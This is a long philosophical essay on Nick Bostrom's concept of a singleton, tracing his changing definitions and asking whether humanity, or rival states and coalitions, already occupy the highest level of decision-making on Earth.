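# Is humanity already a singleton? Bostrom's concept and the question of who decides for the Earth

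## What Bostrom means by a singleton

A singleton is a world order with only one decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of the word in the late 1990s, in discussions of humanity's long-term future. In set theory, the word means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005) set out the concept in a short note, *What is a Singleton?*, which the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* published in 2006. A world government would be one example, but the concept is broader and more abstract.

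He also meant something that may arise in the future. Most of the note concerns how a singleton might form, what good it could do and what could go wrong with it. Yet some of his wording seems to fit humanity as it is now. One might conclude that humanity is already a singleton, because no other creature on Earth competes with it as a whole and no authority on Earth stands above it. One might instead answer that humanity as a whole decides nothing, because rival states and coalitions of states make the decisions. A third view is that part of humanity, such as a dominant state or class, already rules the rest. Much of this disagreement depends on what the word requires, and Bostrom has worded his definition differently at different times.

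### The emails of 1998

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson hosted a debate about the "singularity", the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that greater-than-human intelligence would soon change the world beyond prediction. Hanson collected comments from thirteen invited writers, then opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, credited Bostrom with the idea of a future "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998) replied on 8 September, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, that this could mislead, since a singleton might choose to keep a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself. He repeated his earlier definition of a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and whose behaviour "is constrained only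 by physical nature and by self-imposed standards".

Nearly all of this definition describes the power's situation. It has no outside rival, and only the laws of nature and its own rules constrain it. Bostrom does not mention taxes, territory, the suppression of revolts or how the power reaches its decisions. But something with "behaviour" and "self-imposed standards" has to be able to act and to bind itself, so a boulder alone in an empty universe would not be a singleton, even though it would face no competition.

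By November, Bostrom (1998) was less satisfied and told the list that he was "still looking for a really good definition". He said that a singleton need not have one mind and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. The concept had "more to do with global efficiency". As an example of what he was excluding, he cited a paper by Hanson in which rival colonists race outward through space and burn up resources as they go. That future was incompatible with his hypothesis because it would be globally wasteful. He did not specify what purpose the efficiency should serve. A singleton might adopt any of many goals, such as letting humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion.

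This is a real change from September. Hanson's colonists, taken together, might have no external competitor, but the way they treat one another disqualifies them as a singleton. Yet Bostrom had also allowed fierce competition inside a singleton, if the singleton wanted it. The two emails are consistent if a singleton can contain competition that it permits and could stop, but not competition that nobody can stop. Bostrom does not state this distinction explicitly, but his later definitions come close to it.

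A week later another member of the list, McCluskey (1998), objected that the right name for what Bostrom had described was "Noncoercive world government", and that the phrase sounds odd because it is hard to satisfy all of one's desires at once. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, answered the same day that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. If people lived as uploads (minds transferred from brains to computers), the singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or to stop others by force from forming their own communities.

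The two may have misunderstood each other, since McCluskey's "desires" could equally mean Bostrom's wishes for his concept or the wishes of the people living under a singleton. The reply is still informative because it describes a singleton that fixes the conditions under which everyone else acts, without giving orders, so thoroughly that theft is impossible rather than illegal. McCluskey had a point that this sounds like a job for a government, and the email leaves it unclear whether anything less than a government could do it.

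### The definition of 2005, part by part

Bostrom worded the definition differently in two papers from the following years. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey of threats to humanity's survival and potential, calls an organisation a singleton if there is "only one independent agent" at its highest level. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which he continued to revise after the 2005 note was in print, uses the phrase "only one independent decision-making power". The note has the fullest definition, and each part of it rules something out.

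Whether an agency is "single" depends on the domain and on who can reach it. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they are too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. For humanity today the domain is the Earth, and no independent colonies or known aliens are within reach.

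The "highest level" is the level whose decisions no higher authority can overrule. There may be any number of deciders below it. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous variety of agents with their own aims, and he adds that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could set the singleton's goals. A city council, for example, makes decisions but is no rival to a national parliament that can overrule it. If there were two parliaments that nobody could overrule, however, there would be no singleton.

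Bostrom then gives the agency two powers. The first is the ability to prevent any threats, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. In the 1998 wording, a power only had to be free of outside competition, which can be a matter of luck. A tribe alone on an undiscovered island could pass for the singleton of its island. By 2005, the agency had to be able to stop competitors, both inside and outside. The tribe would fail that test if it could not repel a warship, or if a feud between two families could split it permanently.

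The other power is "effective control over major features of its domain", with taxation and territorial allocation as the examples. States routinely do both, but the examples probably reflect Bostrom's worries about the far future. In 2002 he had already suggested taxing some ways of life so that others could survive beside them, and Hanson's race through space is a race for territory that nobody has yet allocated. An agency that could neither tax nor allocate territory could not deal with either danger.

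The remaining term, "decision-making agency", is the loosest part of the definition. Bostrom explains it only through examples, which give it a very broad meaning.

### How wide an "agency" can be

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, or an uploaded person who had become superintelligent and taken over the world. Each of these has an identifiable decision-maker, though it need not be conspicuous. Bostrom imagines a machine that the world's inhabitants hardly ever notice, which enforces a few background conditions such as general security and otherwise leaves them alone. Bostrom also includes a stable alliance of leading powers, which is looser than a government but still has identifiable parties who have agreed to something.

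A singleton formed by convergence has no particular person or body in charge. In the 2005 note, Bostrom holds that if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, those values, together with everyone who embraced them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense and a singleton. He had considered the idea earlier in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), where he asked whether advanced civilisations might all grow alike, for instance because their superintelligent machines would all discover the same sound reason against colonising space indiscriminately. Such civilisations would act alike because they think alike, without having to consult one another, and this could explain why nobody has visibly colonised our part of the galaxy.

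"Fundamentally the same values" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that everybody wants the same state of the world, which leaves them little to fight over, although they may still get in each other's way for lack of a plan. It could also mean that everybody wants the same thing for themselves, such as to be rich, which makes them rivals. Bostrom presumably means the first, since only agreement about how the world should be could turn many cultures into anything like one agency.

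His other unusual example is a moral code that enforces itself, without a legislature or police force. The code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can tell who complies, outsiders find it in their own interest to join, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society", so a worldwide custom of shaking hands would not qualify.

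So an agency in this sense needs no mind of its own and no head, and apparently nobody ever has to decide anything for the whole. It does need some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. Bostrom writes that a singleton need not be a monolith "except in the trivial sense" of having one. The condition is trivial for a world government, since governments consist of such procedures, but not for a large population with some values in common. The EA Forum's entry on the term, which refers to Bostrom, sets a standard somewhere in between, by which humanity would be a singleton if it behaved "roughly like a coherent agent". Philosophers of group agency disagree about how much organisation that takes, and Bostrom's examples do not settle the question.

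### Why he wanted the concept

It is unclear whether an agency must have the two powers in the 2005 definition to count as a singleton, or whether Bostrom only means that any agency alone at the top would have them. He writes that they would be "among its powers", which could mean either. They appear under the heading "Definition", which favours the strict reading. But a little later he says that the "one essential property" all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, which is neither of the two powers.

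A coordination problem is a situation in which separate agents, each acting on its own interests, reach a result worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Suppose two states must each choose whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a payoff of 3; if both arm, each gets 1; if only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its neighbour does, a state does better by arming (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). So both states, reasoning correctly, arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had armed. An agency with authority over both could prevent this, for example by imposing a penalty of 2 for arming. A state with an unarmed neighbour would then get 2 by arming and 3 by not arming, and a state with an armed neighbour would get −1 by arming and 0 by not arming, so neither would arm. Game theorists would call the case without the penalty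 a prisoner's dilemma, and many of them reserve "coordination problem" for milder cases, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, but Bostrom uses the term more broadly.

In 2002, Bostrom needed the concept for a similar case on a larger scale. He imagines a future in which minds can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Minds that devote some of their resources to unproductive "hobbies" grow more slowly than minds that only work, and may eventually disappear. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everybody else, but that would make it less productive, and societies without the tax would outcompete it. Bostrom later draws the general lesson that when local powers control selection within their borders, selection reappears among the powers themselves. Only an agency with no competitors above or beside it can escape this, which is why he insists on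 a single agency at the highest level.

Bostrom puts republics, dictatorships, machines and moral codes under one word because he thinks that, in the long run, an intelligent species that can solve global coordination problems may take a very different course from one that cannot, whatever form the solution takes. His 2005 note lists arms races, the race for space, extreme inequality and undesirable evolution as the problems he has most in mind. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a singleton by this ability, as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. It could be anything from a democracy to a strong set of self-enforcing global norms.

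A singleton need not solve every problem it is able to solve. A world dictator who let two provinces run an arms race for his own amusement would still be a singleton. Singletons could also be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom thinks a bad one would lack the checks that limit the damage a bad state can do, because it would have no neighbours. When a state ruins itself today, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and its reformers have happier countries to copy.

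### The forecast, and whether a singleton must be permanent

The singleton hypothesis is a separate claim, which predicts that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom considers it "more likely true than not". He points to the growth of social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence might help bring a singleton about. So might a catastrophe, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. Cryptography might hinder it by making central control harder.

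The historical trend is weaker evidence for a future singleton than it looks. Many earlier mergers happened under pressure from outside rivals, but the last step, from many sovereign states to one world order, would have to happen without any. Bostrom's technological arguments don't have this weakness, but they depend on inventions that he thinks could make a singleton either more or less likely. His definition doesn't specify when a singleton would exist, so a reader can doubt his forecast and still ask whether one exists now, or conclude that one does without accepting his reasons for expecting it.

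Neither Bostrom's 2002 definition of a singleton nor his description in *Superintelligence* includes permanence. In 1998 he treated permanence as part of a forecast. His "singleton thesis" claimed that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future", and the word "permanent" would have been redundant if every singleton were permanent by definition. By 2005 he had dropped both that word and the near date from the hypothesis. He wrote only that a future singleton "might be perpetually stable", which could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to prevent internal challenges. He had made a similar point in 2002, warning that a misguided world government might hold humanity back permanently if it could make itself safe from insurrection.

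Some popular summaries nonetheless define a singleton as an agency that *permanently* prevents threats to its supremacy. LessWrong's *Singleton* uses almost the same wording without "permanently", which is closer to Bostrom. He would hardly have raised perpetual stability as a further possibility if he thought it followed from the definition. An agency that can deal with every threat that exists today may be unable to deal with one invented later. The mistake is easy to understand, because an agency able to prevent any threat to its existence sounds like one that can last as long as it likes. If the definition required permanence, nobody could establish that humanity is already a singleton, however united the world was, because nobody can observe the future.

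Without it, the answer depends on which of Bostrom's wordings one applies to the present. Humanity has no external competition on Earth, and only nature and human rules constrain it. If humanity is a "power" at all, the 1998 wording fits it rather well. Bostrom remarked in the 1997 essay that "we" could easily make our society free of crime if "we" means all living humans, but not if it means you and me. Humanity's power likewise consists of what people could do if all of them did it. The 2005 wording is harder to satisfy. It requires an agency that makes decisions, can suppress internal threats, and controls things like taxes and territory. States seem to do all this separately, while humanity as a whole seems to do none of it. But the same note accepts a shared set of values or a self-enforcing code as an agency, so the lack of a world government does not by itself prove that humanity is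 not a singleton in this sense.

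## The case that humanity as a whole is already the singleton

The view that humanity is already a singleton draws on Bostrom's 1998 wording. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. A singleton is a power with no external competitor.
2. Nothing outside humanity competes with it on Earth.
3. Humanity is a power, in the broad sense in which Bostrom uses such words.
4. So humanity is a singleton over the Earth.

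Nobody seems to have defended this argument in print, and Bostrom clearly doesn't accept it. He calls it "an open question" whether Earth-originating life will ever form a singleton, and he worries about a nation trying to create one by force "in a multipolar world". He would hardly have written either phrase if he thought a singleton already existed. A LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of world government also treats the absence of "outside opponents" as a future condition, and its examples of such opponents are competing regimes, which exist today. Still, a definition can cover cases its author didn't have in mind.

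The conclusion follows from the premises if the first is a complete definition. Bostrom's 1998 wording also includes a clause about what may constrain the power, but this makes little difference, because people made the treaties, laws and customs that limit what they do.

### What Bostrom's text offers a defender

A defender of this view could use Bostrom's note and emails to answer the obvious objection that humanity is a collection of quarrelling states with no central authority. Bostrom says that a singleton need not be monolithic and may contain agents with disparate goals. He also warns against picturing every singleton as a large, rigid bureaucracy prone to micromanagement, so humanity's lack of a headquarters does not refute the claim. He even suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies", so that one bad system could not ruin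 everyone at once. A distant observer who saw nearly two hundred states trying out different laws and economic policies could mistake them for such an arrangement.

But these passages only remove objections to the claim that humanity is a power, without giving a reason to believe it. A singleton may contain agents with disparate goals, but that doesn't mean every collection of such agents is a singleton. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which has elections, courts and a parliament as well as a varied population.

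The claim also looks easier to support than it is because "power" can mean either something strong or something that acts, as when historians speak of the great powers. Humanity is plainly strong, but under Bostrom's definition a singleton must be something that acts.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the same distinction between strength and organisation. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a summary of one chapter for an online reading group, explains a threshold that Bostrom defines there. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" means "being internally coordinated and having no opponents". Human intelligence already passes. Humanity therefore has the abilities a wise singleton would need, but it might lack the wisdom,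 the coordination, or both. By this definition, even if humanity has no opponents, it must also be internally coordinated to be a singleton.

### Hazards and opponents

The premise that nothing outside humanity competes with it is stronger, although this depends on what counts as competing. An opponent has aims and can adjust how it pursues them in response to what others do. An asteroid could destroy humanity, but it has no aims, so it is a hazard rather than an opponent. A rough test of whether something is an opponent is whether it would ever make sense to threaten it, bribe it or bargain with it.

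Other animals have aims that can conflict with people's. A tiger may stalk a villager, and rats and locusts compete with people for grain. But to compete with humanity as a whole, a species would have to contest human control of the planet, and none does. In a discussion of the 2026 LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake, one reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans to rule anything, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment "on a whim" faster than the ants could adapt. "On a whim" is an exaggeration, since fire ants are hard to get rid of, but the reply is right that a species can flourish alongside humanity without being its rival.

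Scholars disagree about why humans became dominant, but the argument requires only that they did. Bostrom credits a slight expansion of their cognitive abilities over those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objects that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Human dominance was also once less complete. Until roughly 40,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared Eurasia with the Neanderthals, who hunted some of the same animals and could presumably fight back. Whether they were outside opponents depends on whether they were part of humanity, and Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement about what that word means, even among people who discuss humanity's extinction.

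Pathogens are a harder case than animals because they seem to respond to what people do. Doctors introduce an antibiotic, and within a few years some bacteria resist it. This happens because the drug kills the vulnerable bacteria and the survivors multiply, not because any bacterium planned it. Nobody can deter bacteria or make peace with them, so they are an unusually adaptable hazard rather than an opponent. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus, the opponent would be the group, whose members are human.

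*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes Bostrom's remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of the catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter applies the remark to both plagues and world wars. A defender of the view that humanity is already the singleton can agree about plagues, since the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people without challenging anyone's rule. But world wars involve agents with aims on both sides. They count as ripples only because the remark considers winners and losers together, and humankind's survival doesn't show that humankind was doing anything.

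The clearest hazard is an asteroid, which might end humanity but could not govern the Earth afterwards. The 1998 definition explicitly allows physical nature to constrain a singleton. The 2005 definition is less clear, since it mentions the ability to prevent "any threats (internal or external)" to the singleton's existence. If natural hazards count as threats, even a perfectly united world republic would not be a singleton if it could not stop a large enough comet. Bostrom probably had agents in mind, as he discusses rival states, colonies and aliens in the note but no natural disasters.

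Extraterrestrials would have aims and might be much stronger than humans, but nobody has detected any. In the discussion below Grace's summary, one reader argued that the simplest explanation is that there are none, since some species has to be the first. Another thought that the galaxy might have 100 billion planets where life could evolve, so the chance of an encounter was not negligible. The lack of detections is consistent with both views. The premise is therefore probably true, but it would be false if an undetected civilisation were close enough.

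### What "within reach" requires

Under the rule in Bostrom's note, a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies or aliens "within reach of Earth". Its status therefore depends partly on its neighbours. It could stop being a singleton just because aliens had arrived, without any change in its own laws or powers.

Bostrom does not say what reach involves, though he describes separate singletons as "out of causal contact". In physics, this normally means that not even light could pass from one to the other, which is a very strict condition. Earth and the Andromeda galaxy are in causal contact in this sense, even though an order to attack sent from Andromeda today would take about 2.5 million years to arrive.

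"Within reach" suggests a more practical test. An outsider is within reach if it could affect Earth strongly and soon enough that decision-makers here would have to take it into account. A colony on Mars would easily be close enough, since signals take between about three and twenty-two minutes to cross the distance and spacecraft take months. The colony would also have to be independent, able to feed itself and refuse orders from Earth. A base that took its orders and spare parts from Earth would belong to Earth's domain. It is enough that the outsider can reach Earth, even if Earth can't reach the outsider.

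This rule causes a problem for the argument that humanity is already a singleton. The inhabitants of a space colony would presumably be human, or descended from humans, but Bostrom still treats them as outsiders once they are independent, so belonging to the same species isn't enough to make them part of the singleton. If independence makes a group an outsider, then independent countries separated by an ocean or a guarded border might be outsiders to each other too.

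A defender can answer that Bostrom was talking about a different candidate, a government of the Earth. The colonists would be outside that government but still part of humanity, which would have spread to a second planet. This answer is consistent, but it also means that no human group, however independent or hostile, could ever compete with humanity from outside. On this view, Earth and Mars would still be one singleton even if they bombarded each other for a century.

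### An island with three clans

If the lack of outsiders were enough to make a singleton, any isolated population would be one, even one in permanent civil war. The concept would be trivial, since calling a society a singleton would mean only that it had no neighbours.

Imagine an island inhabited by three clans of 300 people each, surrounded by an ocean no boat can cross. The clans raid one another every summer. They have no common chief or council, and no truce has lasted. All three cut timber from a single forest of 3,000 trees, which grows back at a rate of 300 a year. Each clan needs 100 trees a year for houses and fuel, and cuts another 100 for walls against the other two. Together they cut 600 trees a year, so the forest shrinks by 300 a year and will be gone in ten years. Every clan would prefer that all three lower their walls and the forest survive, but a clan that lowered its walls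 alone would lose its village.

The islanders as a group have no external competitor, and only nature and their own customs constrain them. If isolation is all that matters, they are a singleton, and they will still be one when they cut down the last tree. Twenty hermits who lived on the island and never met would also be a singleton by that standard.

Bostrom can't have wanted this result, since the clans can't solve their largest coordination problem. He contrasts a singleton with a world that has "a large number of independent agencies at the top level", but three clans are enough to lose the forest, even though three is not a large number.

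A second island also has three clans and no chief, but its clans follow a rule that no clan may cut more than 100 trees a year. If one clan breaks the rule, the other two join forces to burn its extra timber, so no clan gains by cheating. Together they fell 300 trees a year, 300 grow back, and the forest survives. This island is arguably a small singleton, of the kind Bostrom imagined arising from a self-enforcing code. The two islands are equally isolated and differ only in how the clans deal with one another, so isolation can't be what makes the second one a singleton.

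Something like the first island has existed on a larger scale. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes futures in which competition pushes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". He thinks some of the most important changes in history already came about this way, including the rise of agriculture, which on his account spread through competitive pressures and not by choice. No other species was contesting the planet at the time, yet humanity's way of life changed completely without humanity choosing it. Assadi lists three conditions that could each, in principle, stop such pressures: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. All three concern how people stand towards one another, and the absence of outsiders is not among them.

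Humanity's lack of opponents may even weaken the case that it is a singleton. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) claims that minds and polities are only ever "relatively unified", that they become so by acting together against external resistance, and that they quickly fall back into incoherence once the resistance is gone. If this is right, the stronger the evidence that humanity has no opponents, the less reason there is to expect it to act as one. The claim is too sweeping. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was largely closed to foreigners and had some two centuries of internal peace, although fear of foreigners was one reason for closing it. The essay also argues against complete unity, which Bostrom never required. But many alliances have broken up after defeating a common enemy, so anyone who treats humanity's isolation as evidence of unity has to explain why a lack of opponents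 wouldn't divide humanity too.

### Rome, the Aztecs and the "Lonelyton"

A defender might reply that small singletons are acceptable. Bostrom makes the concept relative to a domain, and an isolated island or a continent could be a domain.

A commenter defending the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes this idea further. A reader had thought that becoming a singleton might not be very hard, because the largest fairly coherent entities on Earth seem to control a growing share of its resources. In reply, the commenter suggests that the word "singleton" implies eternal stability, and offers a weaker concept, the "Lonelyton", which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can exert effective control over its domain. The commenter says Lonelytons have existed before, "relative to smaller worlds", and lists Rome, "the Khanate", the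 Aztec Empire, Uruk, Calvin's Geneva, the British Empire and the Atlantic order after the Cold War.

The list is meant to show that being alone at the top does not end competition. At its height, the British Empire was inventive and helped produce the Industrial Revolution. Then it stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts kept competing. The commenter predicts the same for any future singleton that stops improving.

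Several of the examples are odd, however, if a Lonelyton is meant to be alone. Rome fought the Parthians and then the Persians for centuries, and the British Empire had France, Russia and later Germany within easy reach. Calling the Mediterranean or the British possessions a "smaller world" doesn't put the neighbours out of reach. If it did, every household would be a singleton within its own home. In Bostrom's sense, a domain is bounded by how far others can reach, and the new definition drops this condition. It also drops the ability to prevent threats, which both Bostrom's note and the usual forum definition include.

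On this point the Earth is a better candidate than Rome, because it is bounded by distance rather than by a border. But Bostrom's 2005 definition requires a decision-making agency without equals. Rome had a decision-maker in its emperor and senate, whose decisions were carried out across the territory, but it also had rivals. Humanity has no rivals, but it has no obvious decision-maker, so neither case satisfies the definition as it stands.

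The Aztec Empire is the most useful example on the list, because it had no known opponent across the sea until the Spanish arrived. In 1400 the peoples of the Americas and those of Europe, Asia and Africa could not, for practical purposes, reach one another. If isolation makes a population a singleton, the Earth had at least two of them, and both ended when Spanish ships began to cross the Atlantic regularly. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the same reading group, argued about how Cortés could then conquer an empire of millions. One credited the superior technology of his few hundred men. Others pointed to disease, and to the many local rebels and malcontents who joined the Spaniards. If the rebels mattered that much, the empire's divisions were hard to see while it was isolated, and Cortés could find allies because the people living there had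 never been one power.

### The defender's best reply

A defender could accept that the warring island is a singleton and cite Bostrom's remark about a tooth-and-claw ecology. But Bostrom was describing competition that a singleton might choose. The island's clans never collectively chose their war, and they have no way to call it off.

A better reply is that the triviality objection leaves out part of the argument. In that argument, a singleton is a *power* without competitors, and humanity is such a power. The hermits and the warring clans do not qualify because they are not a power. The defender can say that humanity is more like the second island, since its states trade, keep many of their treaties, run a common system for international post and air traffic, and together got rid of smallpox.

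This keeps the argument from being trivial, but the argument now depends almost entirely on the premise that humanity is a power. The definition is unobjectionable once "power" is taken seriously, and few people will insist that ants or asteroids compete with humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion will now do so because they doubt that humanity as a whole acts.

In the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reader named diegocaleiro proposed a very weak kind of singleton that can hold back the pressures of evolutionary competition and does nothing else. The researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. But some part of even this singleton has to notice when competition is going wrong and stop it, which the clans with the shrinking forest cannot do.

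*Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a paper on probability that discusses Bostrom's thought experiments, describes an imaginary body called UN++. Any decision that UN++ makes about human action "will certainly be implemented". If all humans decided to do something physically possible, nobody would be left to prevent them, so a unanimous humanity would resemble UN++. But UN++ can also make decisions that some people disagree with, and those people will carry them out anyway. Anyone who argues that humanity is already a singleton still has to explain what it means for humanity to decide something, as opposed to some of the people in it.

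## The case that states and coalitions are rival agencies

Historians can usually trace a decision that affects the whole planet to a government. The United States decided to build an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union built its own a few years later, but humanity as a whole made neither decision. On the view that there is no singleton, states and coalitions normally make the largest decisions, and the strongest of them cannot overrule one another.

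Two such groups are enough to rule out a singleton, whether the smaller states are independent or a great power quietly runs some of them.

### Bostrom's description of the present

Bostrom himself describes the present in a way that supports this view. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether some future invention might by default devastate the civilisation that made it. He calls today's world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features:

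- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems and protecting what everyone shares, particularly when national security is at stake.
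- **Diverse motivations.** People and states want many different things. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

The lack of global governance matters most here, because Bostrom says the one property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. Diverse motivations are evidence only against a singleton formed by convergence.

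The word "reliable" allows for some cooperation between states, and Bostrom gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. A defender of the opposite view could therefore say that humanity is a singleton that does its job badly. But one of Bostrom's examples suggests that rivalry could keep states from acting on an interest they all share. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Calculations soon showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead left a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because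 they feared that Germany was not waiting.

In that story, both sides might prefer that humanity wait, but neither can make it wait. So Bostrom treats the resulting disaster as at least partly a failure of coordination.

### Anarchy and the society of states

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any government over states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) as a way of arranging authority. Some people within a state are entitled to give orders that others have to obey, but no state is entitled to command another or obliged to obey one. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, John Ruggie's 1983 review of the book, sums this up as a "horizontal organization of authority relations". Because no higher authority will protect a state, each has to look after its own security, which Waltz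 called self-help.

Anarchy in this sense has little to do with how much violence there is. Waltz pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed as many as 20 million people, and the American Civil War killed about 600,000. A country may be bloodier than the relations between countries, which have no government over them, but its government has a recognised right to act against the violence.

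Waltz also had an explanation for why the world can look organised when nobody is organising it. He compared the states system to a market, where firms trying to make money together produce a price that none of them chose and all of them have to live with. Similarly, states trying to be safe tend to produce a balance of power, because a state that grows too strong frightens others into arming or forming alliances. It would therefore be a mistake to treat this balance as a foreign policy that humanity chose.

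By the end of the century many scholars thought that democracy, trade and international institutions had made this picture obsolete. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, agreed that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumes are gone, but denied that this had happened. He argued that new weapons and faster communications had changed how states behave, but that only the end of anarchy would change the system itself.

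The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave a different account in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), published two years before Waltz's book. He argued that states without a ruler have more than fear and self-interest to guide them. In his terms, states form a system once they affect one another enough that each must take the others into account. They form a society when they also "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules" and work together in common institutions. For example, governments on the brink of war still usually let each other's ambassadors go home unharmed. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a chapter in a volume marking the fortieth anniversary of *The Anarchical Society*, calls international society his most enduring idea.

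Someone who argues that humanity is already a singleton could use Bull's account. Bostrom accepts that a self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton, and the rules of international society are partly self-enforcing. A government that breaks them may lose the recognition, embassies and trade it gets by keeping them.

People can share rules without being able to decide anything together. Hundreds of millions of people follow the rules of English grammar, but English speakers as a group have no way to choose a policy. When two governments read a treaty differently, each usually acts on its own reading unless both have agreed to accept a court's. Bull thought that, without a government above them to interpret and enforce their rules, states mostly do this themselves.

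The content of the rules is an even larger obstacle. Bull listed the independence of individual states as a basic goal of international society and the balance of power as one of its institutions. That balance is meant to stop any state from dictating to the rest. Bostrom requires a moral code to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society. The one goal that the society of states may pursue fairly consistently is to keep anyone from becoming the world's single highest authority.

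### How to tell a rival agency from a faction

A set of rivals can look much like one agency with quarrelsome parts. Danish political parties attack one another every day, and nobody concludes that Denmark is several agencies. The view that states are rivals therefore needs a criterion, and three questions about a group seem to provide one:

1. Does it have its own procedure for reaching decisions?
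2. Does it have means of its own, such as money, weapons or territory, that it can use without anyone's permission?
3. Is it free of any larger body that could overrule it?

A group that can decide and act is a faction of a larger agency if that agency can overrule it, and a rival agency if no larger agency can. Overruling a group here means reversing its decision and keeping it reversed, with consequences the larger body would actually accept. A legal right that nobody can enforce does not meet this test, and neither does the ability to destroy the group if the attacker would be destroyed too.

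A political party elects leaders, adopts a programme and spends its members' subscriptions, but it is normally a faction because the state can overrule it. In 1956 West Germany's Constitutional Court banned the country's Communist Party, which lost its property and its legal existence. A ruling party can be more than a faction. China's Communist Party controls the state. The army answers to it, and no court or parliament there is in a position to ban it.

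A multinational firm may be richer than many countries, and it can play governments off against one another by moving its factories or profits. But it still relies on states to enforce its contracts, and each state can tax or seize what lies within its borders. The East India Company is probably the hardest case. At its height it had an army of some 200,000 men, governed much of India and could overrule many Indian princes. Yet it was still a faction of Britain, and when the British Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, the Company had to accept this.

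An armed movement is harder to classify, because its government claims the right to overrule it but may be unable to do so. The Tamil Tigers ran courts and a police force in northern Sri Lanka, collected taxes, and had a small navy and a few light aircraft. When they signed a ceasefire with the government in 2002, the government could not overrule them without greater losses than it was willing to accept. The army destroyed them in 2009, but for some years they had been a rival agency within Sri Lanka, although a great power could have defeated them if it had cared enough to try. Whether a group is a rival therefore depends on the domain, just as being a singleton does.

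The European Union is close to being a single agency on tariffs but is a coalition of separate agencies in matters of war. It has elaborate procedures, a court and a budget of roughly 1 per cent of its members' income. It negotiates trade deals as one body, and a member cannot make a separate deal on tariffs. On defence, every government keeps its own army and its own veto. Even where the Union can outvote a member, that member may not comply. In 2015 its interior ministers voted, over the objections of four countries, to share out 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary took none, and in 2020 the Union's court ruled that it had broken the law. Any member can also leave, as Britain did.

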